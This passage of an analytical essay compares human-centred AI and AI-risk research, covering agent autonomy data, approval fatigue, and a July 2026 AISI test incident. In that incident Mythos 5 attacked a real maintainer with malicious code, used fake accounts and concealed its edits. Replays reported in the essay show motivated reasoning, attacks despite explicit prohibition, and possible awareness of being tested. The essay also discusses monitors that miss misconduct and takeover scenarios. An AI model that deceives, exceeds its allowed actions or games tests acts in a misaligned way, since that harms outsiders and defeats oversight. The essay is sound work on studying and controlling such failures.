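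That gap disappears when the calculation weights contributors more equally, which suggests that a minority of very active people account for it. They are most likely the people the paper calls "fleet operators", who use many agents at once. Colleagues reviewed fewer than 30% of fleet operators' pull requests, compared with about 50% in early 2024. Fleet operators already received less review than others before agents were common, so agents cannot be the whole explanation. The data also exclude informal reviews and AI use that leaves no trace.

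### How much independence users give agents

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The figure comes from the company's analysis of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people used an agent that, until recently, asked for permission before running commands or changing files unless users chose otherwise. New users let it proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions. That share rose with experience, to over 40% by about 750 sessions, as The Decoder also reports. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

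That is still a form of control by Shneiderman's definition, but it depends on people watching, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how many problems they missed. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

Anthropic concluded that people gave agents less freedom than the agents could handle. It compared how people used agents with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half the time. But a user who needs a higher success rate has good reason to give an agent shorter tasks, and the estimate does not cover damage an agent might do while attempting a long one.

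Permission requests may give users less control than they appear to. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users accept 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A better test would be how often users reject dangerous requests.

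In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most of its plans, so automated checks now decide whether most actions can go ahead. Anthropic reports that these checks matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, though it sells the product and chose the measures. The result is what we would expect from the diagnosis example when reviewers are inattentive and the system is good. Anthropic also reports that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, but those customers may already have been more productive.

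The change supports the forecast that agents will act with little human direction. It also shows that a product's default setting can affect how much people supervise an agent, even if the model's abilities stay the same.

### The July 2026 test incident

The clearest recent case of supervision failing happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose job is to test AI safely. AISI was running agents through a cybersecurity challenge in which each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs.

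Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

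The institute did not describe this as an escape. It had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off safeguards against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the challenge had no solution within the rules. Nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the behavior went on for three days before staff noticed unusual network traffic. They stopped all the runs within about an hour of noticing it.

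The mistake in the instructions does not fully explain the agent's behavior, which also occurred in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

### What the replays found

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident at AISI with simulated responses and no internet access. During a long task, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from just before the attack, after adding up to 16 statements to its summary. These statements made it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

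With all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 attempts, counting preparations as well as completed actions. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. About four statements were enough to make that its more common answer. The model could evidently draw the right conclusion from the information, but it did not act on that conclusion during the task.

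The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts (12%), though with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The instruction stopped most of the attacks, which the 16 facts about the maintainer had not done.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as part of the simulation. When asked about this, it cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, though many human programmers do too. In 12%, it treated the year 2026 as a sign that the setting was artificial, although the model itself came out in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such errors, all of which favored continuing the attack. Less capable Anthropic models made these errors less often, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The researchers call this "motivated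 reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the assigned task.

They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the others in 8% or fewer. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly described the results it received as fabricated.

Newer Anthropic models behaved much better. Mythos 5.1 made the attempt in 0.3% of runs, and Opus 5.5 never did. But they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to recognize that researchers were testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The improvement could therefore reflect better values or better detection of tests.

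### Faulty supervision or misaligned agency

The two fields could agree about what Mythos 5 was able to do in July and still explain its conduct differently. A human-centered researcher would start with the institute's decisions. The institute gave a powerful system open internet access, a task that was sometimes impossible within the rules, and no clear limits, and didn't monitor it. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, takes a similar view in Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, where he identifies a lack of monitoring as the common failure. On this view, calling the agent "rogue" lets the people who configured it avoid responsibility, a danger Shneiderman described in 1997. It was also a person who stopped the attack, by reviewing the code.

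An AI risk researcher would pay more attention to the deception. The agent deceived without being asked to, because deception helped with the task, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. It still did so when it had better information and, in a few replays, when it was directly forbidden to. Motivated reasoning could also defeat supervision. In a separate incident at Anthropic, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, the company's monitoring system would probably have missed the misconduct because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

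The evidence for misalignment is strong if the term means breaking limits that the designers intended, but much weaker if it means having a lasting goal of one's own. Mythos 5 was trying to complete its assigned task, and AISI found no attempt to break into the institute's own systems. The incident shows that a system without a hidden goal can still deceive people to finish a job, so the distinction between a tool and an agent with its own goals is less reassuring than it sounds.

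UK AISI accepts parts of both explanations. Its August report concentrates on access, monitoring and test design. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI also treats alignment failures as a contributing cause, but insists that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

Anthropic was at least as critical of its model, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It had already identified biased reasoning as a recurring problem in its September analysis of other incidents. Anthropic and AISI differ over the newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents improved training and awareness of being evaluated as the two possible explanations for their behavior. AISI's researchers are unwilling to credit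 training until they can rule out awareness.

Several further tests would help to separate the explanations.

| Test | Result that would point to setup and supervision | Result that would point to misaligned agency |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent a solvable task and clear limits from the start | Attacks stop | Some attacks continue |
| Tell it that someone is watching, then that nobody is | It behaves the same way | It breaks the rules mainly when unwatched |
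| Offer extra access that would not help with the task | It ignores the offer | It takes the access anyway |
| Use tests that newer models cannot recognize as tests | They still behave well | They attack as Mythos 5 did |

The results could be mixed. An agent that attacks only when an attack helps with its task would have no general desire for power, but it would still be unsafe to leave alone with a difficult job. The test with extra access matters most to the risk researchers' larger argument, because a badly designed challenge could not explain why an agent collects access it does not need for its task.

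AISI's researchers suspect that the motivated reasoning arose because training favored models that reasoned their way to whatever conclusion let them finish, but they didn't have enough information about the training to check. Anthropic could train two versions of a model, one rewarded for finishing tasks by any route and one penalized for crossing limits, and compare them in the same scenarios. If the difference disappeared whenever the models recognized a test, the penalties would have taught the model to be cautious when observed, and outside supervisors would still be needed everywhere else.

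## Researchers who share a forecast and still disagree

Jakob Nielsen, a founder of usability research, expects superintelligence soon, but he thinks people will have no trouble controlling it. If human-centered researchers and risk researchers disagreed only because their forecasts differ, a human-centered researcher who came to expect superintelligence within a few years would start to share risk researchers' worries and recommend similar work.

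Nielsen and the other writers discussed here are individual cases, so they can show which assumptions divide people with similar forecasts, but not how common their views are in either field.

### Nielsen: superintelligence without desires

Nielsen (2026), in *UX Roundup*, expects superintelligence (AI that does everything better than the most talented person) around 2030. He used to think people would keep three roles: agency (deciding what AI should do), judgment (choosing among the options it offers) and persuasion (of other people). He now expects AI to have better judgment than people by 2030.

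His argument starts from lion tamers, who control animals much stronger than themselves because people are smarter than lions. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar comparison, with tigers, as a warning that people might lose control once they are no longer the smartest. Nielsen admits that his analogy fails if taken literally, since a superintelligence would be smarter than its tamer. He relies instead on where desires come from:

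1. Animals want to survive, dominate and reproduce because they evolved.
2. People designed AI, so it did not evolve.
3. AI therefore has no such desires.
4. Without desires of its own, AI will do what people tell it.

The theory of instrumental convergence challenges the last step. The owner's instruction to keep packaging costs low for ten years gave the agent a reason to stay switched on, even without animal instincts. The second step is also doubtful, because training can give a model tendencies that nobody designed.

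Both sides could cite the July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute and its replays. Mythos 5 deceived people to finish its task, but it usually obeyed an explicit instruction not to attack. However, somebody has to think of that instruction, and a superintelligence could presumably find many routes to a goal that its owner would never think to forbid.

Philosophers such as Thorstad and Tarsney doubt that instrumental convergence is strong enough to predict a takeover, so Nielsen's conclusion could be right even if his argument is wrong. Drexler gave a better argument for that conclusion, which is that developers can train very capable systems to do limited tasks. But safety would then depend on which tasks people assign and how they train the systems, and both can go wrong.

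In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make a forecast much like Nielsen's but reach the opposite conclusion. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the charity that Karnofsky reviewed in 2012 under its earlier name. They would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. They expect that building it with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction, because a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and the wrong ones. They want an aggressive policy response to prevent this, while Nielsen advises people to make the most of being animals. Since both expect superintelligence and could agree on 2030 as its date, they disagree mainly about what goals it would have.

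Even if Nielsen is right about desires, most people could lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. If AI replaced workers, officials and artists, people could lose their influence without any AI system seeking power. Nielsen himself expects companies to thrive with less than 10% of their current staff. The owners might still decide what AI does, while everyone else had little say.

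### Morris: preparing human–computer interaction for AGI

Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author of the *Levels of AGI* framework, describes in a talk abstract, *AGI is Coming... Is HCI Ready?*, how she went from being skeptical about AGI to believing that it is less than a decade away. She concludes that human–computer interaction (HCI) needs a new research agenda, as we would expect if different forecasts explain the disagreement between human-centered AI and AI risk research.

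In "HCI for AGI", Morris asks the field to develop new interaction techniques, physical devices, design methods and ways of evaluating systems. The talk adds several harder problems:

- How should designers build interfaces for systems that may deceive their users, intentionally or not?
- How can users judge an answer if the system reached it in a way that is unlike human thinking or too complex to follow? HCI researchers call the difficulty of working out what a system has done the "gulf of evaluation".
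- How can researchers evaluate a technology whose side effects on society may appear only after its release?

The first two questions resemble risk researchers' work on overseeing systems more capable than their supervisors, but Morris approaches them from the user's side. An interface for the packaging agent could show each claim in the agent's report next to the email or invoice that supports it. The shop owner would then catch many honest mistakes. But a system good at deception might still choose misleading emails or leave out the important ones.

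The agenda leaves out how to train a system not to deceive, how to stop it from copying itself or altering its logs, and whether companies should delay building AGI. The framework Morris helped write lists misalignment as a risk of fully autonomous agents, so she does not deny these dangers. She more likely chose problems her own field has the methods to study. She also argues that HCI must not become a "second class citizen" to AI research. Her new forecast changed what she thinks HCI should study, but it did not lead her to make alignment or containment her program. Two people with her forecast could reasonably divide the work without disagreeing about the danger.

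### AI as Normal Technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, much as Shneiderman does. They do not speak for human-centered AI, though, and their main evidence comes from the history of technology. They treat it as a separate question whether a user should think of a system as a tool or as something like an intern. Shneiderman and Shah's exchange was largely about that question of wording.

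Narayanan and Kapoor call today's AI a "normal" technology, a term they also use for technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to remain normal for the foreseeable future, transforming the economy over decades while people and organizations mostly stay in control and more and more jobs consist of controlling AI. They also want AI treated as normal, which means preparing for many kinds of shock rather than concentrating on preventing superintelligence.

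They expect slow effects because a technology has to pass through several stages before it changes society. Narayanan lists these stages and what slows each one in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Language models | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | A model may be capable without being reliable |
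| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and safety matters |
| Adaptation | Highly personalized services | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

The last two stages make up diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. The slides cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each hour of use about 25% more productive:

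0.5% × 25% = 0.125%, and 3.5% × 25% = 0.875%

The figures are old, but they show why Narayanan and Kapoor care about how much people use AI as well as how many use it.

They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are costly. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. A program could master chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because developers could not safely put them on more roads until the cars had improved.

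### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, the ability to change its surroundings. A model can become more capable in a laboratory, but it usually gains power when people give it money, accounts or machines. A diagram in *AI as Normal Technology* shows greater capability leading to greater power and then to loss of control. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains that people who expect superintelligence assume capability will bring power, so they concentrate on preventing powerful systems from escaping control. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want institutions, incentives and regulations to keep capable systems from becoming so powerful.

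They also doubt that AI can far surpass people at most important tasks. More computing power brings a huge advantage in chess, but progress in medical research also depends on knowledge that nobody has yet, and getting it may require slow experiments. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction had not been disproved by May 2026, when the best AI systems on Metaculus were still well behind its professional forecasters.

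Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help. A problem for this view is that, in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the people or the AI alone.

To control AI, they favor methods that do not depend on a model having good goals. These include auditing systems before release, monitoring them in use, and giving each program only the access its task needs, a security rule called "least privilege". They do not want a person to approve every action, because the reviewer would start approving requests without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win. Anthropic's users accepted 97% of permission requests, which may be an example of such unchecked approval.

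They make a similar argument about misuse. A model cannot easily classify a persuasive email as fraud or advertising. More information about the user could improve the classification, but collecting it would violate least privilege and create new risks. They therefore put more trust in email filters and browser warnings, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) go further in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, writing that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The July incident offers mixed evidence. Monitoring and tighter access would probably have prevented most of the harm the agents attempted, and neither requires a scientific breakthrough. But a government institute that specializes in AI safety had not used them. Even if the methods are easy, the argument also depends on organizations applying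 them.

The guide predicts gradual effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, and its authors think a sudden breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their position. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* notes that Narayanan has described AI "oracles" that chief executives could leave most big decisions to. Its writer thinks such systems would be close to AGI. So the word "normal" describes how society will absorb AI more than how capable AI will be.

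### Replies from the AI 2027 team

*AI 2027* is a scenario, also published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. In its worst branch, the United States and China rely on misaligned AI systems to defend against each other, and the systems make a deal with each other. Its writers replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The writers expect AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and consider this their biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. Several of their other objections would still apply if progress were slower.

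They argue that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system, while its doctors consult ChatGPT on their own. The adopters that matter most in their scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have built it. METR's estimate that AI has helped double the speed of progress at Anthropic supports this point. Demirer and colleagues found a small rise in software releases, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that the wider economy will change more slowly.

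Two calculations show how both sides could be right about adoption. Economic growth depends on what typical companies do, but an accident may depend on the least careful one. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance per year of giving a dangerous system too much access. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

The average company would be very careful, but it is more likely than not that at least one company would make such a mistake. This matters only if everyone else could not recover from that company's failure.

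The two teams disagreed even about current adoption. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The questions covered different uses, so the figures do not necessarily conflict, but each team chose the figure that fit its expectations.

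According to *AI 2027*, there is no reason to expect AI capabilities to stop at the human level. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while AI needs decades of driving data, but this may be because AI learns inefficiently, which future systems could improve. *AI 2027* also rejects the objection that intelligence is too vague to measure. It is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet obviously is. Similarly, an AI system could be so far ahead of humans that the exact definition of intelligence would not matter.

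They accept that monitoring and restricted access can work while AI is close to the human level, and might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as they think Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But they expect a superintelligence to find ways around these controls. They compare the problem to espionage, in which a government needs good computer security but also has to know that its own agents are loyal.

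The teams also disagree about how much evidence to demand before acting, which a capability forecast cannot settle. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero, and they consider numerical estimates of it too poorly grounded to guide policy. The *AI 2027* writers answer that predicting a COVID-19 pandemic in early March 2020 also depended on unproven assumptions, and that waiting for certainty was a mistake. They also note that Narayanan and Kapoor take other hard-to-quantify harms seriously, such as the erosion of social trust.

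Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the reply point by point because they thought it had misidentified the main disagreements. The *AI 2027* writers think self-improving AI would remove most obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor think many obstacles lie outside the AI system, so better technical design could not remove them. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

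### The joint essay of November 2025

Kapoor and one of the *AI 2027* writers attended a workshop in July 2025, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and failed to find them. Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* writers then listed eleven points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The most important idea is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, act on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people. Before it arrives, they agreed:

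- AI will mostly function as a tool, and industries will hand over tasks gradually.
- It could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, in 2029.
- It will be at least as important as the internet.
- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own.
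- Governments should build expertise and require transparency, while companies should submit to independent audits and avoid secret, rapid improvements in AI.

They also agreed that spreading AI through the economy is generally good and that strong AGI in the next decade would not be a normal technology.

| Question | *AI 2027* writers | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median years of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon; people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
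| How would it arise? | AI automates AI research | Through long experience in the real world, not in a laboratory alone |
| What if AI improves itself? | Capabilities rise very quickly | Other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, could slow it down |
| Do we need alignment? | It is extremely important for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | It helps, but other controls can also manage the effects |

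The first three rows concern forecasts, so this dispute partly supports the claim that expectations divide people. However, Narayanan and Kapoor define strong AGI partly by how people use a system. So when they concede that strong AGI within a decade would refute their view, they mean AI that has overcome the obstacles to adoption as well as the technical ones.

The eleven agreements show that people can want many of the same policies while holding very different long-term forecasts. Similarly, the LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but says their policy conclusions may be correct, partly because it would be too risky for a country facing such an unusual technology to slow its own defenses.

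Part of the shared forecast has already proved too slow. The five writers expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and that it would be unable to work alone for long periods before strong AGI. In November 2026, Anthropic's research system proved an open conjecture about quantum computing after working for days. If capability forecasts drive recommendations, this result should have changed some of the writers' recommendations.

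### Faster progress, but institutions first

That same month, Kapoor and Narayanan set out their updated position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. They still think changes in people and organizations will set the pace of its effects, and they still want society to prepare for shocks. They call this preparation, or resilience, the most neglected defense against AI risks and treat alignment as one part of a broad set of defenses.

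Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between AI and its effects. Many AI company leaders are high on the first axis and low on the second because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues put some of the industry's harshest critics in the same corner because those critics mainly want to slow the growth of capabilities. The opposite corner contains people who treat existing professions and organizations as fixed and want technology to fit around them. The three writers themselves aim to be high on both axes.

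Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where AI might discover drugs much faster but clinical trials would still take years. Someone who sees only AI's potential may overlook the trials, and someone defending the current system may point to the trials and stop there. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask next whether regulators could speed up testing, perhaps by allowing more of it to be done in computer simulations.

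Human-centered AI usually starts by studying current users and their work. Kapoor and colleagues also want to study how people use AI, but they seem more willing to redesign the institutions around those people.

Self-improving AI now gets more attention than in 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere near it. Their new nonprofit research group, STABL, plans to measure progress toward it by giving AI agents long, open-ended research projects. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. The rejections are consistent with the weak scores on TASTE, although an agent can speed up research even if it can't write a good paper alone.

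These writers have therefore responded to new evidence by changing what they measure much more than what they recommend. This counts only moderately against the claim, because their 2025 position already allowed for rapid progress. A stronger test would be a result they had said would change their minds, such as AI that can improve itself without people.

### Which assumption divides them

| Writers | Capability forecast | AI's goals | Human control | Recommended work |
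|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen | Superintelligence around 2030 | No desires of its own | People keep deciding what AI does | Use AI, and develop human agency and persuasion |
| Bensinger and colleagues | Superhuman AI probably within two decades | Very likely the wrong goals | Expected to fail with current methods | Aggressive policy to prevent it |
| Morris | AGI within a decade | Systems may deceive users | Better interfaces and evaluation can help | Prepare HCI for AGI |
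| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Advanced AI, with gradual effects over decades | Misalignment is possible, but catastrophe is speculative | Possible without solving alignment | Resilience, auditing and monitoring |
| AI 2027 writers | Self-improving AI within 2 to 10 years | Misaligned unless alignment succeeds | Outside controls fail against superintelligence | Alignment, with controls to buy time |
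| Kapoor and colleagues, 2026 | Fast progress, slower effects | Alignment is one defense among many | Depends heavily on institutions | Reform institutions and build resilience |

Most of these writers expect very capable AI and disagree mainly about what would keep it under human direction. Nielsen relies on AI having no desires, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on controls outside the system. Bensinger and colleagues expect neither to be enough for a superintelligence, as does *AI 2027*. Morris's work depends instead on what her field can contribute, and she could accept several of these views about control.

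*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the issue as a "capability-control gap":

gap = AI's consequential capabilities − society's capacity to control them

Society's capacity includes what developers, governments and technical safeguards can do to understand AI and stop it. Two people can forecast the same capabilities and expect different gaps because one has more confidence in those controls. Neither quantity has a unit, so the formula cannot be used to determine whose confidence is justified. According to the paper, AI need not surpass people at everything to be hard to control, since a more limited system can cause trouble if it makes many important decisions.

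The disagreement about AI capabilities is linked to the disagreement about whether outside controls will work. *AI 2027* holds that such controls could work on limited systems, so a much lower capability forecast would change its recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor say that faster technical progress alone would not change theirs, which depend instead on whether outside limits will hold.

People could agree about all of this and still want different futures. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The employee did not prefer this outcome but thought it much better than extinction. Teslo objects that even such hopeful visions leave people little room to govern themselves. Human-centered AI aims to keep people in control, so its supporters would have reason to object too, however kind or competent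 the AI ruler was.
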